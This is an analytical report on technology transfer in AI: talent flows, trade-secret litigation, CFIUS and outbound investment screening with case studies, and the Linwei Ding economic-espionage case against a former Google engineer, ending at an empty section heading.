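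Hiring data cannot yet show how much recruitment adds to a firm's AI capabilities. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to track moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. In 2022, the top tenth of the firms that received AI workers took in 73% of them, up from 56% in 2010. Firms that became more central in this network had a slightly higher market value the following year, after allowing for the size of their AI workforce. This is consistent with workers bringing experience with them, but it could also be because firms with good prospects attract both investors and staff. The study counted only moves within the United States, Europe or South-east Asia, and it did not measure whether the firms' models improved.

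### How fast methods spread

Reasoning models show how long a secret can last. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model in November, and Google followed in December. In January 2025, DeepSeek published its method and the weights of its finished model, R1. xAI and Anthropic released their own reasoning models in February. OpenAI therefore had about two months before a rival had something similar, and four months before a training method was public.

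It is hard to know how much of this was leakage. Several laboratories had been working on related ideas, and OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. But o1 itself had shown everyone that the approach worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw the same effect with nuclear weapons, where Britain's 1952 test helped persuade France that a country of its size could build a bomb.

Published methods spread just as fast. In December 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan described Muon, a new procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training. By February 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot had adapted it to larger models and reported that it needed about half the computing power of the standard method. In July Moonshot released a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon. Moonshot's own contribution to the public method was keeping it stable at that size, which took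 its engineers about seven months.

This openness may not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that companies increasingly keep their algorithms unpublished for commercial reasons, and that protecting these secrets has probably received less attention than protecting weights. The less laboratories publish, the more a rival gains by hiring someone who knows their methods. For now, a specific trick seems to stay exclusive for a few months to a year, so a laboratory that relies on recruitment to keep up has to hire repeatedly.

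### How American laboratories treat people who leave

Most leading American AI companies are in California, which enforces almost no agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Federal trade-secret law also prevents courts from blocking a new job merely because of what a person knows. Britain is more willing to enforce such agreements. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff there to stay away from competitors for up to a year. A year is long enough for many specific secrets to become outdated.

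American companies mainly rely on confidentiality agreements and lawsuits, which protect files better than skills. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) explains that trade-secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge and experience, and that confidentiality agreements do not stop expertise from spreading as researchers change jobs.

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had poached employees to obtain xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 and dismissed it permanently in June. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might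 have done so. She also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not encouraging theft (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). A company can therefore lawfully learn a good deal by questioning a recruit.

Apple's dispute with OpenAI is larger, although it concerns consumer devices rather than AI models. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees, alleging a coordinated scheme to take confidential information (Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). In August Apple alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used such information (Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*).

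OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November, accusing it of learning about an unreleased device by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, 2026). OpenAI also alleges that Apple sets up departing employees so that it can accuse them of theft (CBS News, *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*, 2026). Apple denies the counterclaims and says that OpenAI is under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information (Inquisitr, *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, 2026).

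OpenAI says 400 people have left Apple to join it. Apple has so far accused at least 13 of them. Some of the others may have taken files without Apple noticing. But even those who took nothing brought their experience of designing Apple's products, and Apple has no legal claim to that experience.

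## Investment as a route to technology, and the decisions that blocked it

A company that buys a rival gets its files, machines, contracts and data, and usually keeps most of its staff, while a company that hires one of the rival's engineers gets only what that person remembers. Even a small investor may learn things that a departing employee could not lawfully reveal, because the firm agrees to share them.

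### Ownership, control and access

Ownership is a claim on a company's value. Control is the power to decide important matters, such as who runs the company or whether it sells a patent. Access is the ability to see information and facilities that outsiders cannot.

Owning part of a company, controlling it and having access to its technology often go together, but not always. In early 2025 Google owned about 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. A fund with 20% of a start-up may control it if a contract lets the fund choose the chief executive. A data-centre operator that owns no shares in an AI company may have that company's model weights on its machines.

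Investors obtain a company's technology through access to it. Ownership mostly determines who gets the profits, but managers find it hard to refuse access to a controlling owner, who can replace them if they object.

### What an investor can learn at each stage

Before investing, a buyer carries out due diligence by examining the firm's accounts, contracts, patents and products, usually under a confidentiality agreement. At an AI developer, this could include unpublished test results and plans for the next model. Sellers tend to hold back source code and weights, but they want to impress the buyer, so their engineers answer questions. The buyer keeps this knowledge even if the deal collapses. The parties normally ask for government approval only after agreeing terms, so a review comes too late to prevent this first disclosure.

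Even an investor who owns only a few per cent of a company often has a right to regular accounts and budgets. American investment rules do not count financial information as technical, but an AI developer's budget shows how much computing power it has rented and for how long. A competitor could use this to estimate the size of the next training run.

A board seat gives an investor more, because a director votes on strategy and receives papers before each meeting. An observer receives the same papers and attends meetings but cannot vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI from late 2023 until July 2024. Board papers may reveal which projects are working, who leads them and which ones the company has abandoned, but they rarely describe an algorithm in enough detail to copy it.

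Tacit knowledge moves mainly through joint ventures and licences, because the owner of the technology often promises to help the partner use it. In 2016 the American chipmaker AMD licensed processor designs to joint ventures in China for $293 million plus royalties. The ventures' server chips went on sale under the name Hygon. In June 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the companies involved. AMD had not sold a stake in itself, so the deal fell outside the usual scope of investment screening.

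An investor who has met the team also knows whom to hire. The investment agreement may forbid poaching for a time, but it is unlikely to bind every company the investor has ties to.

*Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) describes how Kateeva went through several of these stages. The company, founded by MIT scientists, built printers for making the OLED displays used in phones and televisions. American venture funds backed it at first but lost interest in expensive manufacturing. In 2016 it raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including the display makers BOE and TCL. A 2019 loan agreement strengthened the Chinese investors' control. The founders and senior engineers began to leave, and manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China. Kateeva might have failed sooner without the Chinese money, so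 it is hard to say how much the United States lost by allowing the investment.

Townsend and four other economists looked for this kind of learning in patent records, studying foreign companies' investments in American start-ups from 1976 to 2015. After an investment, patenting in the start-up's field rose in the investor's home country, and the investing company became more likely to cite the start-up's patents. Paine and colleagues report that the effect was two to three times as large for Chinese companies as for the average investor. Some of the effect may have another cause, since a company that plans to enter a field is likely both to invest in it and to file patents in it. Patents also record little know-how, so the study could have missed the transfers that matter most in AI.

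### What CFIUS can review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy. President Ford created the committee in 1975, and a 1988 law allowed presidents to block deals.

Until 2018 CFIUS could review a deal only if it might give a foreign investor control of an American business. A large minority stake or a contract could be enough to give control. But CFIUS generally could not review a deal in which the investor took 15% and a board observer's seat, with no power over decisions.

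The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, which became law in August 2018, closed much of this gap for businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can now review even a small stake in such a business if it gives the investor access to unpublished technical information, a board seat or observer role, or a part in important decisions about the technology or data. An early draft also covered technology that American companies put into joint ventures abroad, as AMD had done. Congress removed that part and left such transfers to export controls.

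The review rules treat investment funds separately. A fund's general partner chooses the investments and deals with the start-ups, while its limited partners supply the money. If an American general partner runs the fund, a foreign limited partner can avoid review as long as it cannot direct the investments, dismiss the general partner on its own or see the start-ups' technical information. Paine and colleagues point out that a general partner could get around these limits by briefing a foreign limited partner over dinner, and neither would have any reason to report it.

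Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. Some became mandatory in November 2018, at first for critical technologies in 27 industries. Since October 2020, a filing has instead been required if the American firm would need a licence to export its technology to the investor. A foreign government's fund must usually also file if it acquires a quarter or more of the votes in a sensitive business.

The export test fits AI poorly. Critical technology mostly means items on the export-control lists. The Commerce Department added the weights of the most powerful closed models to its list in January 2025, but announced in May that it would rescind the rule. A developer with nothing on the lists may be free to accept a foreign investor without telling anyone. CFIUS could still examine the deal on its own initiative, for instance because the developer holds personal data on millions of users.

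A full filing, called a notice, starts a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with a 45-day investigation. A short filing, called a declaration, gets an answer within 30 days. CFIUS can clear the deal, impose conditions or refer it to the president. *CFIUS at 50*, by the American law firm Kirkland, describes one such condition, the proxy agreement, under which someone acceptable to CFIUS exercises the foreign owner's voting rights. The owner still receives the profits but no longer controls the company.

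CFIUS also searches for deals that the parties did not report, known as non-notified transactions, using tips, press articles, company databases and classified intelligence. It can review such a deal however long ago it closed, while British ministers have up to five years after closing to do so.

CFIUS does not review ordinary hiring, because it reviews deals in which a foreign investor acquires an interest in a business. Tencent did not acquire any shares, assets or rights in OpenAI when it hired Yao Shunyu. It is less clear whether CFIUS could review a mass hire. In March 2024 Microsoft recruited most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and agreed to pay it about $650 million, mainly to license its models. If a Chinese company made a similar deal, CFIUS could argue that it had in effect bought the business.

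### The caseload

CFIUS published its 2025 figures in August 2026. The table shows them beside the 2024 figures, which come from the law firms Kirkland and Pillsbury.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings reviewed | 325 | 347 |
| Full notices | 209 | 207 |
| Short declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Notices withdrawn and deals abandoned | 7 | 10 |
| Notices involving Chinese investors | 26 | 33 |
| Critical-technology filings involving Chinese investors | 16 | 8 |
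| Unreported deals examined | 98 | 90 |
| Official inquiries into unreported deals | 76 | 62 |
| Filings requested for unreported deals | 12 | 9 |

There are fewer Chinese deals than notices because parties often withdraw and refile notices to gain time. Kirkland estimates that the 33 Chinese notices of 2025 represent at most about 15 separate deals. Investors from allied countries file most critical-technology cases. Japan led in 2025 with 20, followed by France with 16.

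CFIUS identified thousands of possible non-notified transactions in 2025, examined 90 and opened official inquiries into 62. Most of the thousands were probably harmless, but outsiders cannot check how well the committee chose which ones to examine. Pillsbury thinks the fall in inquiries reflects a staff shortage rather than a policy change, since lapses in government funding suspended deadlines for more than 120 days.

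Congress also requires an annual assessment of whether any country is running a coordinated strategy to buy American critical-technology companies. The public version for 2025 contains no finding. CFIUS says it cannot meaningfully summarise the intelligence agencies' view without revealing secrets. A strategy counts as coordinated only if a foreign government directs it, so a company that buys technology for its own commercial reasons doesn't qualify, even if its government welcomes the purchase.

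### Chips and electronics

In November 2016, Canyon Bridge, a new investment fund based in California, agreed to buy the Oregon chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor for $1.3 billion. Lattice makes chips that customers can reprogram after manufacture. Within weeks, Reuters traced the fund's money to China's central government. President Trump blocked the deal on 13 September 2017. The administration cited the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role, the security of the chip supply chain and the US government's use of Lattice products.

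Canyon Bridge never owned Lattice, so it could have learned only what Lattice disclosed during due diligence and the ten-month wait. Blocking a purchase before it closes is the most effective kind of block for this reason. But the fund still had its money, and later that month it agreed to buy Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics processors, for £550 million. Britain let the purchase go ahead. In 2020 the state investor behind Canyon Bridge tried to put four of its people on Imagination's board, but dropped the plan after British politicians objected.

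Britain acted differently over Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company, already owned 14% of the factory and bought the rest in July 2021, reportedly for £63 million. On 16 November 2022 the British government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86%. The government's main concerns were that the site might return to making compound semiconductors, which use materials other than plain silicon, and that its location could give Nexperia access to expertise at neighbouring firms in South Wales.

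Nexperia had run the factory for sixteen months by then and could have copied any process in use there. But the order still kept it from taking technology that the site had yet to develop, which was what the government most wanted to protect. The American company Vishay bought the factory in 2024 for $177 million.

The sale of Jupiter Systems shows how long an unreported deal can last. Suirui, a Chinese video-communications company, bought the Californian firm without telling CFIUS. The U.S. Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. Suirui Group Co., Ltd* (2026), dates the purchase to 28 February 2020 and CFIUS's first request for a filing to March 2024, four years later. Jupiter makes equipment for large video walls, and Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Takes Unprecedented Action to Enforce CFIUS Divestment Order* (2026) lists the CIA and the National Security Agency among its customers.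 CFIUS feared that someone might compromise Jupiter's products to read data from military and infrastructure systems or to disable them.

Talks about safeguards failed, and on 8 July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui to sell within 120 days. Suirui received two extensions but missed the final deadline in February 2026. The Justice Department then sued, the first time a US administration had gone to court to enforce such an order.

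The government dealt with access, control and ownership one at a time. According to Paul, Weiss (2026), the president's order immediately restricted access to Jupiter's source code, technical information and American facilities. On 26 May 2026 a federal judge appointed a receiver to run Jupiter, which ended Suirui's control. Suirui kept its shares and appealed. Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) explains that the judge did not require proof of misconduct, because the risk came from what control would allow Suirui to do.

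Suirui could have copied Jupiter's technology at any time in those five years, and a sale would not undo that. But a sale can stop a hostile owner from tampering with products that American agencies have yet to buy, which was the government's main fear. The delay was still costly, and in June 2026 the receiver expected Jupiter to run out of cash within a month.

Even small acquisitions can be reviewed. In April 2024, HieFo, a company registered in Delaware and controlled by Chinese citizens, bought EMCORE's chip business for $2.92 million. EMCORE had already decided to leave the business, which made chips from indium phosphide, a material used in lasers for fibre-optic links, including those in AI data centres. HieFo did not report the purchase, and CFIUS found it later.

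On 2 January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo to sell the assets within 180 days. According to the law firm Cleary, the Treasury cited possible access to EMCORE's intellectual property, know-how and expertise, and possible diversion of the chips away from American customers. The order barred HieFo from accessing unpublished technical information until the sale, according to Paul, Weiss. But HieFo had already owned the assets for twenty months. One of its founders, Genzao Zhang, was also a former EMCORE vice-president, so he knew parts of the business before the purchase and would still know them after a sale.

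### Biotechnology

Deals that regulators allowed can be as informative as those they blocked. In September 2012 the Chinese gene-sequencing company BGI agreed to buy Complete Genomics, a Californian firm with its own sequencing method, for about $118 million. Complete Genomics was short of money. Its American rival Illumina made a competing offer and warned that the Chinese purchase would endanger national security. CFIUS cleared BGI's bid in December, and the deal closed in March 2013.

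Until then, BGI had depended heavily on Illumina's machines. In 2015 it launched a sequencer based on Complete Genomics' technology, and its sister company MGI became one of Illumina's main competitors. In 2022 a US jury found that Illumina had infringed Complete Genomics' patents and awarded $334 million. BGI had bought a method, the rights to it and the people who understood it, so technology plainly left through investment, but openly and with official permission. It is harder to judge whether CFIUS made a mistake. In 2012 the committee was looking for threats to security, not to Illumina's market share, and the deal also gave laboratories around the world a second supplier.

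PatientsLikeMe, a Massachusetts company, ran a website where hundreds of thousands of people shared information about their illnesses and treatments. In January 2017 iCarbonX, a health company in Shenzhen, led an investment of more than $100 million and took a majority stake. CNBC reported in April 2019 that CFIUS was forcing a sale, and the American insurer UnitedHealth bought the company that June.

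CFIUS did not explain its decision, because the law requires it to keep case information confidential unless the matter reaches the president. Observers assumed it was worried about health data. A majority owner could have obtained a copy of the records during those two years, although there is no public evidence that iCarbonX did so. If it had, a forced sale would have ended its access only to records added later. AI training data has the same weakness, because one copy is enough and the original owner may never notice.

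### Foreign stakes in American AI firms

The most careful count of Chinese investors in American AI dates from February 2021, when Georgetown's CSET reported that they made up 5% of the investors in top American AI start-ups and that 20% of these start-ups had at least one. Funding rounds with a Chinese participant raised about $3 billion of the start-ups' $21 billion, but that sum includes what other investors put in. The count predates ChatGPT and nearly all the money that today's leading laboratories have raised, so it is weak evidence of who owns them now.

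The best-known case of a foreign investor being forced out of an American AI firm involved Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. The fund led a $25 million investment in Rain AI in February 2022. Rain was designing chips that imitate features of the brain to run AI with less electricity, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was an early backer. Bloomberg reported in late 2023 that CFIUS had reviewed the deal and made the fund sell its shares. Neither CFIUS nor the companies gave a reason, but American officials were worried at the time that advanced chips could reach China through the Gulf.

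Prosperity7 held its stake for more than a year, long enough to learn Rain's plans and perhaps its designs. Rain was still developing its first product, so there was little finished technology to take. Forcing the fund out at that stage therefore protected more than it would have at a mature company, but it also deprived the young company of a wealthy backer.

Gulf investment in the leading laboratories is harder to assess, because it is open and the laboratories want it. MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala and the AI firm G42 founded in 2024, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in xAI and Anthropic. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic, citing national security, had ruled out Saudi buyers for a block of its shares. An Abu Dhabi fund bought about $500 million of the shares, without voting rights. In July 2025 Wired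 published a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment even though this would probably enrich dictators.

No public evidence shows that any of these stakes gave a Gulf government access to weights or training methods. The stakes are also far below the 25% voting share at which a government's fund must file for review. A purely passive stake can escape review even if it costs billions.

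The greater risk is that a laboratory will come to depend on such an investor. A laboratory that needs a fund's money for its next training run may find it hard to refuse the fund's requests, for instance to build a data centre in the fund's country. OpenAI is working with G42 on a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi. If OpenAI runs its best models there, the weights will be on machines in another state's territory, whoever owns OpenAI's shares. G42 once relied on Huawei equipment, which it agreed to remove before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Conditions on chip exports to such a data centre would address this risk more directly than a limit on shareholdings.

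The United States has good reasons to accept the money, which pays for American research and chips. Gulf funds that it turned away could invest in Chinese developers instead. Washington is making such investment easier. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that CFIUS plans to vet frequent investors in advance from 2027. The underlying policy, which President Trump announced in February 2025, favours investors who can show they keep their distance from China and other adversaries.

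In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, for a reported £400 million. This is the most important purchase of a frontier AI laboratory so far. Britain had no general law at the time for screening investments on security grounds. DeepMind's staff largely stayed in London, but an American company now owns their work and decides how to use it. Britain's 2021 investment law requires buyers to notify the government of acquisitions in 17 sectors, including AI.

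### What screening costs start-ups

While Congress was debating the reform, the venture firm a16z (2018) argued that start-ups already have the strongest motive to protect their technology, since they cannot profit from secrets their competitors also have. The firm's business depends on start-ups raising money. Its argument holds for ordinary leaks but is weaker when a company is running out of cash, as Kateeva and Complete Genomics were. A start-up also does not suffer most of the harm if its technology later strengthens a foreign army.

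Paine estimated the effect of the 2018 reform by comparing start-ups in the 27 industries where filing became mandatory with those in other industries, before and after the change. If both groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, the difference in how they changed measures the reform's effect. Paine and colleagues report that Chinese venture firms funded about 39% fewer start-ups in the affected industries relative to the others, and that the total number of start-ups receiving venture funding in the affected industries fell by 10%.

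The second figure is larger than the loss of Chinese investment alone would explain. Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10% of funding rounds in those industries, so a 39% drop in their activity would account for a fall of roughly 4% if nobody replaced them. The rest of the fall suggests that American investors pulled back too. American firms that used to invest alongside Chinese partners cut their investment in US start-ups by about 29% compared with their investment elsewhere. They had lost partners who shared the risk and helped start-ups enter the Chinese market. Some biotechnology companies with Chinese backers suspended drug projects or licensed them to other firms.

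The comparison has weaknesses. Chinese funds may have moved money from the 27 industries to the others, which would exaggerate the difference. The trade war began in the same year and may have hit sensitive industries hardest.

There is also some evidence that the reform reduced transfer. Before the reform, when a Chinese fund backed an American and a Chinese company working on similar treatments, progress at one tended to accompany progress at the other. Afterwards the link weakened and the Chinese companies fell further behind. This fits the idea that investors had been passing on knowledge, although the Chinese companies might also have suffered from other effects of worsening US-China relations.

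Nobody can yet measure the benefits of foreign investment and its security costs in the same units. Townsend and four co-authors tried to do so with an economic model. In their model, higher barriers to foreign corporate investors made sense if lost technology imposed a security cost of 2.3% of GDP, a figure they took from past American spending on nuclear deterrence. Lower barriers were better if the cost was more modest. The result therefore depends mostly on the size of the security cost, which nobody has measured.

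Chinese investment in the United States has fallen steeply. S&P Global (2026) counted $26.11 billion of deals backed by private equity and venture capital from mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021, $8.89 billion in 2024 and $5.96 billion in 2025 up to 23 December. The number of deals fell from 438 in 2021 to 164 in 2025. These figures cover every industry, and screening is only one cause of the fall, since Beijing has also pressed investors to keep their money at home. Europe received $14.75 billion in 2025, more than in 2021. Chinese investors can still avoid American screening by buying technology in other countries, as Canyon Bridge did in Britain.

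Blocking Chinese investment probably hurts some kinds of AI company more than others. The leading American laboratories can raise tens of billions of dollars without Chinese investors. A young firm that designs chips or builds manufacturing equipment needs a great deal of money before it can sell anything, and it has fewer other sources of funding.

### Why the United States also restricts investment in Chinese AI

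Technology can also move when the investor is American. A good venture firm gives a start-up advice, introductions and help with recruitment, and its name attracts other backers. The US government does not want Chinese developers of military or advanced AI to have these advantages. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's stated aim is to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*).

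The first restrictions, which took effect on 2 January 2025, cover chips, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI model using more than 10²⁵ calculations in training, a threshold far below what today's frontier models use. They must also notify the Treasury of investments in some companies with smaller models. These rules led the Treasury to question Benchmark's investment in Manus.

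Congress put the outbound investment security programme into law in December 2025. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed new regulations, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), and invited comments until 7 December. They would expand the existing restrictions, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*.

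It is unclear how much the restrictions slow Chinese AI. A Chinese hedge fund funded DeepSeek from its profits, and other developers can raise money from state funds, large internet companies or the Hong Kong stock market. American money may matter even less now that Beijing also restricts it.

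## Economic espionage and trade-secret theft: the Linwei Ding case

Investment reviews do not stop an employee from copying his employer's files for a company of his own, but American prosecutors can charge him under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The Act created two offences in the federal criminal code. Section 1832 covers the theft of a trade secret for anyone's economic benefit, and section 1831, economic espionage, covers theft that benefits a foreign government. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, was the first person a jury convicted of economic espionage over AI technology. The judge later overturned that part of the verdict, and his reasons show how hard it is to prove that a theft served a state.

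### The two offences

Both offences require a trade secret, which is information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that is valuable because others do not know it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) charged Ding under both sections for taking the same documents. The sections differ as follows.

| | Theft of trade secrets (1832) | Economic espionage (1831) |
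|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly taking, copying, passing on, receiving or possessing a trade secret without permission | The same |
| Who benefits | Anyone except the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | Not an element |
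| Link to commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service sold across state or national borders | Not an element |
| Maximum penalty per count for a person | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

When someone takes a large company's files, harm to the owner and a link to commerce are seldom in doubt, so in practice the foreign-government element separates the two offences. The government need not be the direct recipient, because the act also covers a "foreign instrumentality", which it defines as an entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A state-owned steelmaker can meet this definition, but a private start-up does not meet it merely by being in China.

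Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts before trial, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments, holding that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure. But he held that prosecutors had to prove Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government itself, not only China as a country or Ding himself. That benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical.

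### An engineer with two employers

Ding grew up in China, moved to California at 23 and worked for two chip-design companies before Google hired him in 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics chips run efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him access to documents about these systems, Google-designed AI chips (TPUs), and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

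According to The Wire China, whose account is based largely on messages prosecutors showed the jury, Ding began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020. The recruiter later put him in touch with six companies. The food-delivery company Meituan thought he had too little experience of developing graphics chips. Another company worried that Google's engineers might struggle elsewhere because its systems were so specialised. In spring 2022 the recruiter introduced him to the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a start-up working on data security. In June Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock.

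By then Ding had started copying internal documents. He pasted text and screenshots from them into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs to his personal Google account. Pasting removed the authors' names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software looked for. He uploaded a first batch of 129 files on 21 May 2022, and by early May 2023 he had uploaded about 1,255 documents, or some 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. These described the design of Google's chips, machines and networking equipment and the software that runs them. A recipient would have learned how to build and operate an AI supercomputer but would not have obtained a finished model.

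In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether he could tell the company's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding, who still worked at Google, replied that it would be better to discuss it in person. He added that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. That is true of general skills, but the law protects trade secrets even when someone carries them only in memory.

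Ding spent the winter in China helping Rongshu try to raise $5 million to $8 million to build a computing platform for training AI models. Several well-known venture firms met him in April 2023, but none invested. One wanted a fuller explanation of how the technology would work. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for technical detail.

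He left Rongshu in late April 2023 and founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that funds and advises new companies. Prosecutors alleged that he deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google. They said his product video showed Google's technology, and that he created an email account in the name of a Google vice-president to write his own reference. MiraclePlus accepted him and invested in Zhisuan for a 7% stake.

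Ding's documented dealings with the Chinese state date from that autumn. He reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was willing to invest 10 million yuan if the founder of MiraclePlus also took part. Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with a university in Sichuan. On 24 November Ding presented the company to investors in Beijing, and his slides named the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon and a research institute under a government ministry as prospective customers. Around early December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai meant to attract researchers from abroad. He wrote that his product would help China match the international level in computing infrastructure.

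Google noticed only after Ding uploaded more files from China on 2 December. When an investigator questioned him by video, he denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material. The investigator closed the case. At Ding's request, a former intern had been scanning his badge at the office so that he would appear to be in California.

Later that month, someone told Google about the presentation in Beijing. Google locked Ding out of its network, found the earlier uploads and called the FBI. Agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. The copying had gone undetected for about nineteen months and might have remained undetected if Ding had not promoted his company publicly.

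### What the jury had to decide

Ding's lawyers argued first that the documents were not trade secrets. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, some carried no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already in patents. The indictment described much tighter security, with access to the secrets limited to employees whose work required it, as well as badge checks, activity logs and confidentiality agreements.

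The jury sided with the prosecutors. The law requires a company to take reasonable measures to protect a trade secret, but the company can still share it with many people if they have all promised to keep it secret. Access on this scale makes theft much easier, though, because any of those people can copy the documents.

The second argument was that Ding had never used, sold or passed on the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded or even opened them after uploading them. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. The prosecution's experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. The two assessments are partly compatible, because documents can save an experienced team a lot of time without being enough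 to build the system. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time employee besides Ding, so it could not have built such a system soon.

Neither offence requires the thief to use what he has stolen. The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage on 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026).

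### Why the judge overturned half the verdict

Judge Chhabria left the theft convictions in place. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that he wrote on 29 June that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts.

The acquittal depended mainly on timing. A defendant must have the required intent or knowledge when committing the act. Every count in the indictment covered the period from June 2022 to 17 April 2023, when Ding was working with Rongshu and seeking money from venture firms. The evidence about state-owned companies, the university and the talent programme dated from September to December 2023, after the uploads had ended.

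Chhabria also doubted what the later evidence proved. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the Chinese government or indicated that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. The judge wrote that by the end of 2023, Ding had merely developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government".

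One of the prosecution's two replies was that the jury could infer Ding's earlier intent from his later conduct. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports prosecutor Casey Boome's argument that Ding could have planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022, since he eventually carried out that plan. Chhabria had called this inference "too great a leap" at a hearing in May.

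The other reply concerned Ding's downloads of the stolen documents from his personal account to his personal computer in December 2023, by which time he was courting state bodies. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that prosecutors presented the uploads and downloads as two instances of the same crime. Chhabria answered that Ding had already stolen the documents and that moving them to another device was not a new theft. He also said prosecutors had never told the jury that the downloads were a theft.

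The first reply is partly persuasive, because the Chinese state is a major buyer of supercomputers. Anyone who planned to build one in China might expect to sell to it, and Section 1831 requires only knowledge of the benefit. But the prosecutors needed evidence that Ding was thinking about such customers when he copied the files. His search for work at companies like Meituan fits the simpler explanation that he wanted a better job and then a business of his own.

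Prosecutors might have avoided the problem by charging Ding with possession in late 2023. Section 1831 also covers possessing a trade secret that one knows to be stolen, and Ding still had the files when he approached state-owned companies. Chhabria might have objected, though, that this possession was also part of a completed theft. If Ding had sent the files to a state body, the transfer would have been a new act with a clear recipient. The ruling therefore helps a thief who starts looking for a state buyer after the theft, but only until he delivers the files.

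### A short sentence, then sanctions

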